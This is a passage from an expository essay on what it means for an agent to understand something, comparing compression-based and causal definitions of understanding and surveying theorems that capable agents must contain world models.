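All the measures except Kolmogorov complexity give low values to both the constant and the random string, as we wanted. They differ on the slow program, and Conway's Game of Life shows why epiplexity has no single value there. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with enough time can predict any later grid by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer with less time can predict better by also learning how objects that emerge on the grid behave. One such object, a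 *glider*, is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, it will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps, and we can work this out without simulating any of them. The best model for the observer with less time therefore includes the behavior of such objects as well as the rules.

A slow program's output may also contain nothing that an observer with limited time can use. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string. For an observer who lacks the seed and has only polynomial time, the n bits of output have a time-bounded entropy close to n and almost no epiplexity. These values reflect how random the output looks to such an observer, whereas its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the combined length of the seed and the generator.

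The same approach also explains AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information. Finzi and colleagues think this measure "clearly" misses what the network learned.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and tracking its loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new item. The loss falls as the network learns, and the area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much structure the network has learned. This method relies on a heuristic to separate structure from noise. They also use a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data generated by another. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

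Epiplexity is still not a measure of understanding. It depends on a dataset and a time limit, but a particular agent may have found only some of the structure in that dataset. It also counts regularities in notation, so it doesn't solve the stenographer problem. And an observer with more time may need a smaller model. In the Game of Life, an observer with less time needs facts about gliders as well as the rules, but it would be odd to say that this observer understands the game better than one who can derive those facts from the rules.

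### Explanations without exceptions

*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) accounts for running time differently. The C-test is an intelligence test in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. An easier item is a, d, g, j, with the answer m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, with the answer g, because the sequence alternates between one series running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one moving forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e). The difficulty of an item is the length of the program that generates it plus the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes. People's results tracked this difficulty and correlated with their scores on IQ tests.

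The penalty for running time is small. Running for a billion years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second adds only about 85 bits.

Hernández-Orallo's account of comprehension also requires an explanation to cover all the data, with no exceptions listed separately. Under MDL, a rule can cover most of the data and a list can supply the rest, if the total is short enough, but the listed data remain unexplained. The no-exceptions requirement therefore gives us a reason to deny that a machine has improved its understanding of a proof by finding a quick rule for one run of symbols and memorising everything else. Wilkenfeld's definition left this case open.

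Taken strictly, however, the requirement also excludes EQUATION for objects falling through air, because the formula then needs a list of small corrections. A milder version, based on sophistication, permits leftovers as long as they have no pattern. This would allow random measurement errors but not the memorised part of the proof, because a logician could shorten it further. The effects of air resistance follow a pattern, so EQUATION would still leave something to understand, which seems right.

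### The weakest hypothesis

People often prefer short descriptions because they expect them to hold in new cases. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that they should instead prefer *weak* hypotheses, which rule out as little as possible while still fitting the known cases. For example, "All things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it rules out nearly everything.

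In Bennett's formalism, an agent has a finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false. A hypothesis is a set of these facts. Its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that include them all. We can see the difference in a slightly corrected version of his example, where each letter stands for a fact and the agent can choose among seven decisions:

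| Decision | Status |
|---|---|
| a b c d j k z | known to be correct |
| e b g d j k z | known to be correct |
| e b c d k | known to be wrong |
| a b h j | known to be wrong |
| a f c d j | not yet met |
| a f c h j k | not yet met |
| e f g h j k | not yet met |

Both "z" and "j and k" separate the correct decisions from the wrong ones. "z" is shorter, but only two of the seven decisions satisfy it, while four satisfy "j and k". The original lacks the decision a b h j, and so omits the hypothesis "j", which is as short as "z" and weaker than either hypothesis he compares.

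Bennett then asks how likely each hypothesis is to extend to a larger task. The agent has not met three of the decisions, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of further correct decisions. The hypothesis "z" allows none of the three, so it fits only the empty set and has a probability of 1/8. The hypothesis "j and k" allows two of them, so it fits four sets and has a probability of 1/2. In general, the weakest hypothesis has the highest probability.

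The proof assumes that the vocabulary is finite, that hypotheses take this form, and that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett accepts that another criterion may do better on particular tasks. If simple environments are more common than complicated ones, as Solomonoff's theory assumes, short hypotheses could again have the advantage. The result also depends on identifying a task with its set of correct decisions. If we instead define a task by its situations and the correct decisions in them, every hypothesis fits exactly one set of decisions for each set of situations. All hypotheses then fit the same number of tasks, so weakness makes no difference.

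Bennett also compared the two criteria on binary arithmetic. A program saw some of the 16 possible cases of an operation and had to recover all 16.

| Cases seen | Addition: weakest | Addition: shortest | Multiplication: weakest | Multiplication: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did better throughout, though with six cases of addition the difference was well within the margin of error. The tasks were very small and used one particular language. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that the language is crucial, because a hypothesis's length depends on how we write it, while how well it generalises depends on what it rules out. In a language that gives weak hypotheses short forms, the shortest hypothesis will also tend to generalise well, which is a reason not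 to treat brevity itself as the cause.

### Compression as a by-product

Queloz and Beckmann link understanding to compression but don't equate the two. On their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data from the domain. Understanding consists in having this model. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding because it follows from the model's ability to predict. Understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, more accurate and more widely applicable.

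Queloz and Beckmann count even errors as a sign of such a model, if the errors follow a pattern. For instance, EQUATION consistently overestimates how far things fall through air.

They also describe what an agent is trying to achieve when it forms a model M:

minimise L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

These are the two terms of MDL, applied to future data, with a weight λ that sets how much simplicity matters. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ high, while an ethnographer interested in what is specific to one culture may set it lower. In practice the agent has to use past data, and setting λ = 1 then gives ordinary MDL.

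Four pressures shape the models that people form:

- *Predictivity*: a model has to tell us what to expect.
- *Storability and manipulability*: it has to fit in memory and be usable in thought.
- *Demonstrability*: experts have to show quickly that they deserve trust.
- *Transmissibility*: teachers have to pass the model on through the narrow channel of conversation.

Queloz and Beckmann explain the compactness of human understanding by our limited memory and our need to explain ourselves to other people. Limited memory rules out enormous models, but a model that fits in memory could still be too complicated to put into words. The need to explain ourselves leads us to prefer a few principles. A system under pressure only to predict accurately should instead develop what they call opaque understanding, where it predicts well using a model too complicated to communicate. They place many neural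 networks and large climate models in this category.

This is plausible, but neural networks are weak evidence for it. Nothing requires them to explain what they learn, but they also have far more storage than a person can consciously work with, and either difference could make them opaque. A better test would compare people who learn the same material with and without expecting to teach it.

The definition also leaves several things unspecified, including where the model ends and the data begin. This boundary affects the total unless λ = 1. In the object world, the table takes 257 bits and the description with three properties takes 153. If all 153 bits count as the model, and the table counts as data stored without a model, an agent with λ above about 1.7 should not use the properties. If only the 25 bits of rules count as the model, and each object's mass, charge and size count as data,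 the agent should keep the properties until λ exceeds about 5.

Queloz and Beckmann do not say how closely a model must match the structure of its domain, or which parts of that structure it must capture. They say explanatory connections matter most, but logical, probabilistic or conceptual ones can be enough for some kinds of competence. So the definition does not settle whether someone who predicts an engine's behaviour from correlations alone understands the engine.

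In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) specifies that the agent's model takes the form of a graph, a set of items with links between them, which the agent must be able to process and manipulate. The graph can compress the structure of the target, and the agent can also compress the graph itself. Suppose four items a, b, c and d have the links a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d. We can list all four links, or say that every pair is linked except a–d and b–d. This saves little here but a lot in large graphs, and it follows the MDL pattern of a general hypothesis plus corrections.

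The links may stand for causal, logical or spatial relations, depending on the task. A driver's graph could therefore link the temperature gauge to the engine without showing which affects the other.

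## Understanding as having a causal model

Under the causal definition, a driver needs a model that predicts what will happen if somebody interferes with the temperature gauge or the engine, so a graph that merely links the two is not enough. The standard format for such a model is the *structural causal model*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### Structural causal models

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by its four parts:

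- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model is about;
- a function for each variable in V, which sets its value from background variables and other variables in V;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In one of their examples, somebody rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and we see only the sum X and the difference Y:

X ← U₁ + U₂
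Y ← U₁ − U₂

The arrows mean that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, not the other way round. Six of the 36 possible rolls are doubles, so Y is 0 with probability 1/6. If we see that X is 2, both dice must show 1, so Y is 0.

To represent an intervention, we replace the function for one variable with a constant and leave the others unchanged. If somebody fixes the display of the sum at 2, the dice can still show anything, so P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) is 1/6, the same as P(Y=0), whereas P(Y=0 | X=2) is 1.

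Pearl distinguishes three levels of question that a structural causal model can answer. The examples are from Bareinboim and colleagues.

| Level | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? | how often the values occur together |
| Intervening | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | how other variables respond when we set one |
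| Asking what would have happened | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | how the same case would have gone otherwise |

The last question is a *counterfactual*, because it concerns a headache that has already gone. To answer it, we infer the background variables from what happened, change the function for taking aspirin, and recalculate with the same background variables. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calls these steps abduction, action and prediction.

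### Three models of the same data

Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1, that X is 1 half the time, and that Y equals X nine times in ten. At least three causal models fit these facts:

- *X causes Y.* A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with a 10% error rate.
- *Y causes X.* A fair coin sets Y, and X copies Y with a 10% error rate.
- *A hidden Z causes both.* A fair coin sets Z, and X and Y each copy Z independently, with an error rate of about 5.3%.

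Hidden causes are common. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, mention that the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude affects both the time and the grade, so advising struggling students to work less would be a mistake.

All three models give the pairs 00 and 11 a probability of 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.05 each. Encoding a pair therefore takes about 1.47 bits on average under any of them, with 1 bit for X and 0.47 for whether Y matches it. "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" also take the same number of bits to write down, so they tie under the MDL rule. The hidden-cause model scores slightly worse, even if the hidden cause is real, because it needs an extra variable.

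The models disagree as soon as we intervene.

| Model | Probability that Y = 1 if we set X to 1 | Probability that X = 1 if we set Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A few experiments would help us choose, but another million observations would not. Suppose we set X to 1 ten times, and conclude that X causes Y if Y is 1 at least eight times. We would reach this conclusion 93% of the time if X does cause Y, and about 5% of the time if it doesn't.

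Knowing the effect of every intervention may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose that X causes Y and that Y normally equals X, but on one occasion X was 1 and Y was 0. We want to know what Y would have been if X had been 0. If a single fault reverses the output one time in ten, whatever the input, then the fault was present and Y would have been 1. But there may instead be two independent faults, each with probability 0.1, one that reverses the output only when X is 1 and another that reverses it only when X is 0. In that case we know the first fault was present but learn nothing about the second, so Y would have been 1 with probability 0.1. Both mechanisms give the same probabilities for every observation and every intervention.

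Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem proves that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open. They sum this up with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's phrase "no causes in, no causes out". An agent can still infer the effects of interventions from observations if it already knows part of the causal structure. For example, if we know that a coin toss decided who received a drug, no hidden factor can explain why the treated patients tend to do better.

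Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, calculates how many bits of causal information observations can leave out. In the simplest case, a fair coin sets one of n variables, and each of the others is an exact copy of one other variable, so the arrows form a tree. The variables are always all 0 or all 1, whatever the tree. There are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, and experiments can distinguish them because setting a variable to 0 also sets everything that copies it, directly or indirectly, to 0. With two variables there are two trees, so the missing information is 1 bit, the direction of the arrow. With ten variables there are a billion trees, so the missing information is about 30 bits.

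These bits don't shorten a description of the observations, so an agent that wanted to compress the observations would have no reason to store the arrows unless it also had to describe the results of experiments or data from several environments. The compression definition can therefore count causal knowledge as understanding only if we apply it to such data.

### What if things had been different?

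Philosophers have also connected understanding with intervention. According to a review of James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Woodward holds that X causes Y if and only if some intervention on X would change Y. On this view, a good explanation answers what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, if a drug explains why a patient recovered, the patient would probably not have recovered without it.

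The reviewer objects that this is circular, because intervention is itself a causal notion. For instance, an intervention on X must not affect Y except through X. Woodward replies that we can know an intervention meets this condition without already knowing whether X causes Y. The reviewer thinks this reply works for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean. The objection matters less here, because we can define understanding as having a causal model without reducing causation to something else.

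Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use what-if questions to measure how deep an explanation is. Suppose a plant's height depends on water and fertiliser according to a simple formula. The formula isn't a law of nature, and it fails if somebody pours a season's water on the plant on the last day. But it correctly predicts the effects of some changes, so it counts as an explanation, though a shallow one. An explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law of free fall, which is essentially EQUATION, covers changes in how far an object falls, but it is wrong on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they cover changes in those too. This gives a graded definition, and it seems right to rank Newton's laws above Galileo's.

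Depth can conflict with accuracy. A general theory of plant growth might predict the height of a particular plant less well than the simple formula does. So EQUATION could still give the better explanation even though LOOK-UP has the higher test score.

Hitchcock and Woodward also give a reason to exclude LOOK-UP altogether. They argue that an explanation must hold for all values close to the actual one. Their example is an artificial version of Galileo's law that is correct for a few chosen heights and wrong everywhere between them. They deny that it explains anything and compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. LOOK-UP fails this requirement too, because it gives answers only at isolated points.

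The complete table for the object world has no such gaps, but it still can't answer some what-if questions. Suppose object 14 is positively charged and somebody neutralises it. An agent with a variable for charge can work out that the test charge and the compass will now give different results, and that the other four experiments will not. The table only describes object 14 as it was before the change. A larger table, like Block's, could cover altered objects too, so the causal definition must also take into account how the agent arrives at its answers.

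### Knowledge of causes

The view that understanding why something happened means knowing its cause goes back at least to Aristotle, and Grimm defends a version of it in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. This view easily handles the case of Wilkenfeld's daughter, which was difficult for the compression definition. She knows that her father is late because a meeting ran long, so she can work out that he would have been home earlier if the meeting had ended on time. A child who knows only when he arrived cannot work this out.

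The main objection comes from a case by Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down, and the fire chief tells the owner's young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy now knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down.

Grimm answers that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy may accept the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring", or he may grasp how the fire depended on the wiring and see that there would have been no fire if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts only the second as understanding, and the fire chief has more of it. Grimm also thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, although a chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds understands it better. If understanding required the chemistry, it could also require the underlying physics, and then hardly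 anyone would understand anything.

Structural causal models make this difference in degree precise. The boy's model has one arrow, from the wiring to the fire. The chief's model adds variables between the two, such as the current and the heat in the wall, so the chief can also say whether a circuit breaker would have prevented the fire.

Pritchard (2014) argues in *Knowledge and understanding* that there are also cases of understanding without knowledge. Suppose most of the people at the scene of a house fire would have misled you about its cause, but you happened to ask the one who told you the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard thinks you may understand why the house burned down but not *know* why, because you got the right answer by luck. Defining understanding as having an accurate causal model allows for this, because the model does not have to count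 as knowledge.

### Elements, relations and four tests

Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016), in *About Understanding*, turned the causal view into a definition for artificial agents. They treat a phenomenon as a set of elements together with the relations between them, which may be causal, part-whole or of other kinds. Some relations hold within the phenomenon, and others connect it to the rest of the world. The agent has a set of models of the phenomenon, and its understanding depends on two factors:

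- *completeness*: how many of the elements the models represent;
- *accuracy*: how correctly they represent the relevant ones.

An agent may have good models of what happens inside a phenomenon and poor models of how it affects other things, or the reverse. Understanding therefore varies in degree along several dimensions. A later paper, *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017), calls understanding perfect when the models capture all the relations accurately and completely.

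Thórisson and colleagues propose four tests, and rank them by how strong the evidence is:

1. *Predict* the phenomenon. This is the weakest evidence, because correlations are often enough.
2. *Achieve goals* with respect to it. The agent has to know which variables it can change and what will follow.
3. *Explain* it. An agent may reach a goal through a trick that works for reasons it has not grasped, so an explanation is better evidence.
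4. *Recreate* it. The agent has to produce a model with everything that is necessary and sufficient for the phenomenon, which exposes anything it has left out.

The two-variable example shows why achieving goals is stronger evidence of understanding than predicting. Suppose X causes Y, and we ask an agent to make Y equal 1. An agent with the correct model sets X to 1 and succeeds nine times in ten. An agent that believes Y causes X predicts observations equally well, but it doesn't expect changing X to affect Y, so it leaves X alone and succeeds only half the time.

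Bieger and Thórisson illustrate the tests with a circuit that adds three binary inputs and has built-in delays. In a prediction test, the agent might have to infer the inputs from the outputs. In a goal test, it might control two of the inputs and have to turn on an output before a deadline while keeping a certain point in the circuit off, which requires reasoning backwards from the goal through the delays. They also explain that recreating something does not require physically building it, since otherwise nobody could understand the solar system.

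It is less clear that explaining should rank above achieving goals. A boy who repeats the fire chief's explanation of a fire is correct, but he could not prevent the next one. The ranking seems right only if explaining also requires the agent to answer follow-up questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

None of these tests defines understanding. In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) note that an agent can complete a task by following instructions it does not understand, or fail one for reasons unrelated to understanding. In the circuit example, an agent might have accurate models but be unable to reason backwards with them.

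### An agent that learned by watching

Thórisson and colleagues built their theory into a system called AERA. It forms many small models, each representing one observed event as the cause of another. It predicts by following these causal links forwards from the present, and plans by following them backwards from a goal.

One AERA agent, S1, learned to conduct TV-style interviews. Its designers gave it some basic types of sensation, one top-level goal for the role of interviewer and four for the role of interviewee, but no grammar or rules of conversation. S1 watched two people interact for 20 hours. Then, in over 20 minutes of recorded conversations with people, it produced 73 utterances with four minor grammatical errors. The researchers found no errors in its other skills, which included taking turns, keeping to time limits, pointing at things, and working out what "it" or "that" referred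 to.

Thórisson and colleagues conclude that S1 clearly passed the tests of prediction and goal achievement, and partly passed those of explanation and recreation. Their evidence for the partial passes is that people can read S1's models directly, and that S1 acted correctly in the kinds of situation it had already observed.

This shows that S1 learned a lot about interviews, but is weaker evidence that its causal links are correct. The order of events can rule out that an utterance caused an earlier nod, but not that both came from a hidden cause, such as the speaker's intention to end a turn. To test this, the researchers could have had an interviewer nod at the wrong moments and checked whether S1 adjusted. According to some theorems, an agent that copes well enough with enough such changes must have learned a causal model, but S1 did not face a systematic set of them.

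The example also shows why we have to say what the agent is supposed to understand. S1 could ask whether making a plastic bottle or a glass bottle releases more greenhouse gas, which is evidence that it understood how interviewers ask questions, not that it understood greenhouse gases.

### How accurate is a model?

*About Understanding* rates each test from 0 to 1 and treats the result as a function of completeness and accuracy, but it gives no formula for either, so agents that make different kinds of mistake are hard to compare. One way to measure error is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Emadi uses it for approximate answers about interventions. Suppose again that X causes Y with a 10% error rate, and that three agents each have a flawed model.

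| Agent's model | Error about observations | Error when we set X | Error when we set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y, with a 20% error rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Y causes X, with a 10% error rate | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The agent with the correct arrow is the worst of the three at predicting observations, but the best at predicting what happens when we set X. On the causal definition, it should count as understanding the system best, so we need to measure accuracy on interventions. We also have to decide which interventions matter. If we only set Y, the agent that believes in a hidden cause predicts just as well.

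Completeness raises a similar problem, because we can divide a phenomenon into elements in many ways. Bieger and Thórisson note that we can describe their circuit as logic gates or as the electronic components inside them. An agent might have a complete model in terms of gates and know nothing about transistors. So both factors require us to specify the level of description and the questions we want the agent to answer.

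### Understanding without causes

People understand mathematics even though numbers don't cause anything. Some of what we understand about the physical world doesn't seem causal either. The review of Woodward's book criticizes him for saying too little about quantum mechanics, where the results of measurements on two distant particles can be correlated even though we can't change one result by intervening on the other. The mathematics of the theory still arguably explains the correlation.

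Grimm responds by replacing causation with *dependence*, of which causation is one kind. He takes several examples from other philosophers. Saint Francis was good because he was benevolent, but his goodness consisted in his benevolence rather than being caused by it. The properties of a whole depend on those of its parts, and Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died. In each case, someone who understands can say what would change if something else were different. Woodward allows a broad use of "causal" that covers any explanation of how an outcome depends on other variables, so Grimm regards the choice between "causation" and "dependence" as terminological. The thesis chapter *General Interventionist Theory* extends Woodward's account to mathematical explanations in detail.

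What-if questions can separate understanding from memorising in mathematics too. If we added a new rule to the system of logic that the students had to prove sound, the experienced logician would know that her proof needed one more step, showing that the new rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. The student who had memorised the proof would not know how to extend it.

However, the broader definition includes dependences whose direction we cannot test by intervening. The angles of a polygon with n sides add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees, so we can calculate the sum from the number of sides, or the number of sides from the sum. The sum seems to depend on the number of sides, but we cannot set one and see whether the other follows, as we can with an engine and its gauge. Supporters of the broader definition need another way to decide which dependences count.

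Even for physical systems, a single set of arrows may not be enough. Lange and Kording describe a ring of dominoes. Any domino can knock over either of its neighbours, so the direction of causation depends on which one we push and which way. People understand this easily, but a standard structural causal model, whose arrows must not form a loop, cannot represent it with one arrow between each pair of neighbours. Lange and Kording suggest that people build a suitable causal model for each situation as it arises. The causal definition can accommodate this if it requires the agent to be able to produce the right model when it needs one.

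### False models that help

Scientists often use models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they exerted no forces on each other at a distance, but it seems to help people understand gases. This is a problem for any definition of understanding that requires the model to be accurate.

Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding does not require truth. She compares an idealised model to a paint sample in a hardware store, which may differ slightly from the real shade but still shows us what it is like. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks the world is so complicated that scientists have to pick out some causal patterns and misrepresent the rest. Michael Strevens, by contrast, argues that an idealisation shows us which factors make no difference. We can set the long-range forces between molecules to zero and still derive how the pressure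 of a gas changes with its volume, so those forces make no difference to that relationship.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Potochnik and Strevens may disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Potochnik wants to explain everything about how a particular gas behaves in its container, while Strevens wants to explain the more abstract fact that the gas expanded. If that is why they disagree, specifying what each wants to explain resolves part of the dispute. The ideal gas law is inaccurate about the gas as a whole but accurate enough about the relation between pressure and volume under ordinary conditions.

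We can treat EQUATION in the same way. It leaves out air resistance, which barely affects a steel ball falling for one second but greatly slows a feather. We can use it to calculate correctly how much further the ball would have fallen in two seconds, but not what would happen if the air were thicker. An agent that has only EQUATION understands how the distance depends on the time, but not how it depends on the air. It would understand the dependence on time better if it also knew when it could ignore the air.

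## Theorems on whether capable agents must have a model of their world

The causal definition concerns the model an agent has, but we usually see only what the agent does. We could learn much more from a test of behaviour if no agent could pass it without a model. Several researchers have tried to prove that doing well enough in enough different situations requires a model of the world. If they are right, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode should agree about any sufficiently capable agent, even though they define understanding differently.

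### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than this slogan. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an even weaker result, that at least one of the best regulators follows such a rule.

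On either reading, the rule may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a doctor has a drug that cures all three diseases found on a ward. Giving it to every patient gets the best possible results, but the doctor could follow this rule without knowing that there are three diseases. To reach a stronger conclusion, we have to require more than success at one task in one environment.

### Coping with changes

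If somebody connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will make a cold room colder. Levine (2026) uses this example in *Math for AI Safety* to explain why an agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to keep track of what affects what. Richens and Everitt turned the idea into a theorem.

In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect the environment, just as a diagnosis does not change the disease. No single decision can be best in every possible state of the environment, which rules out problems such as choosing a treatment when one drug cures every disease.

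The agent then faces a large set of changes, or *shifts*:

- *Local interventions* replace the value of a variable with some function of that value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping 0 and 1.
- *Masking* hides some of what the agent normally observes.
- *Mixtures* apply one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities.

The agent knows which shift applies but cannot practise under it first. Its *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible score under that shift.

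Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly affect the score. If its regret is never more than δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small δ, the error in this model grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the score varies but never its average.

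The converse also holds. An agent with a good approximate causal model has enough information to find decisions with low regret.

### How a switch reveals a probability

In an earlier example, X and Y were each 0 or 1 and matched nine times in ten, and no number of observations could show whether X caused Y. Now suppose Y is a hidden condition, and treatment A cures patients with Y = 1 while treatment B cures patients with Y = 0. We want to know p, the probability that Y = 1 if we set X to 1. If X causes Y, p is 0.9. If Y causes X or a hidden variable causes both, p is 0.5.

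We can find p by watching which treatment an agent chooses. For each patient, we set X to 1 with probability q, and otherwise set Y to 0. The agent knows q but not which change we made. Treatment A then works with probability qp, and B with probability 1 − qp, so an agent with no regret switches from B to A when qp passes 1/2. If it switches at some value of q, then p = 1/(2q).

If X causes Y, the better choice switches away from B at q = 0.56. If X does not cause Y, B is better for every q below 1. An agent that wrongly believed Y causes X would still choose B when q was nearly 1, and would cure about one patient in ten instead of nine.

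We can use a similar method to find the probability that Y = 1 when we set X to 0. If X causes Y, this probability is 0.1, which differs from 0.9, so we can conclude that X affects Y. The full proof repeats the procedure for one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. It starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If it can lose up to 5 cures per hundred patients, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58, and our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. If it can lose up to 10, our estimate could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1. In either case we would probably miss a cause that changed the probability of Y by only 0.02.

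The theorem also limits what training can achieve. An agent that has only observed X and Y together cannot tell whether to switch at 0.56 unless it already knows something about the causal structure. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with all these shifts includes discovering causes, even if nobody describes the task that way.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that has to achieve many different goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can reach any state from any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of these *transition probabilities*.

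A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to some depth, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.7 when it tries to pick up a cup. To recover this number from its behaviour, we give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then succeed *at most* k times in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed *more than* k times. When k is low, the blue button is the better choice. We raise k until the robot switches to red. For a perfect agent, this happens when k reaches the median number of successes. We then estimate the probability by subtracting a half from the value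 of k at the switch and dividing by 100.

| Failure rate | Value of k at the switch | Estimate | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.695 | 0.046 |
| 20% | 69 to 71 | 0.685 to 0.705 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 64 to 76 | 0.635 to 0.755 | 0.145 |

The last column comes from the general bound. If P is the true probability and n is the depth of the goal, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

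A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201, because each attempt takes two steps and pressing the button is one more. Halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep. Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about the environment if it can pursue deep enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception. At a depth of 201, the bound for a transition with a probability of 1% is also about one percentage point, so the agent may have missed the transition entirely.

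For goals that the agent must achieve in a single step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices place no limits on any individual transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is. If it pulls the green lever rather than the red one, the green lever might work 90% of the time or 9%. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a trivial rule can be enough for immediate control but not for goals with several steps.

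Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a model but does not test whether agents built without one learn one anyway.

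### How much causal knowledge?

Transition probabilities are causal in a limited sense, because they describe what happens when the agent chooses an action. Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that not every model that predicts the next state from the last state and action is causal in this sense. If doctors gave a strong drug mostly to the patients who looked sickest, a model trained on their records might predict that the drug leads to death. Such a model is merely predictive unless the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

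Transition probabilities also leave out some causal relations. If the state of an engine includes its temperature and its gauge reading, an agent may predict how each action changes the two without knowing which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with shifts requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. Neither ability generally requires an agent to know what would have happened in a particular case. Nayebi proves that in an environment with any randomness, even a perfect record on the test goals leaves such counterfactual questions open.

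### What the theorems assume

Both methods require us to know the agent's goal. In the treatment example, we assumed that all cures were equally valuable. If the agent valued a cure from treatment A twice as much as one from B, it would switch when qp passed 1/3, so a switch at q = 0.56 would mean that p was 0.6, not 0.9. As Levine notes, many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour, so we cannot recover both without further assumptions.

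Richens and Everitt require that the decision not alter the environment, which excludes most control problems, including driving a car. They expected the theorem to hold without this requirement, and Ceriscioli and Mohan studied that case in 2025. The theorem about goals does not need the requirement, because its agents act on the environment all the time.

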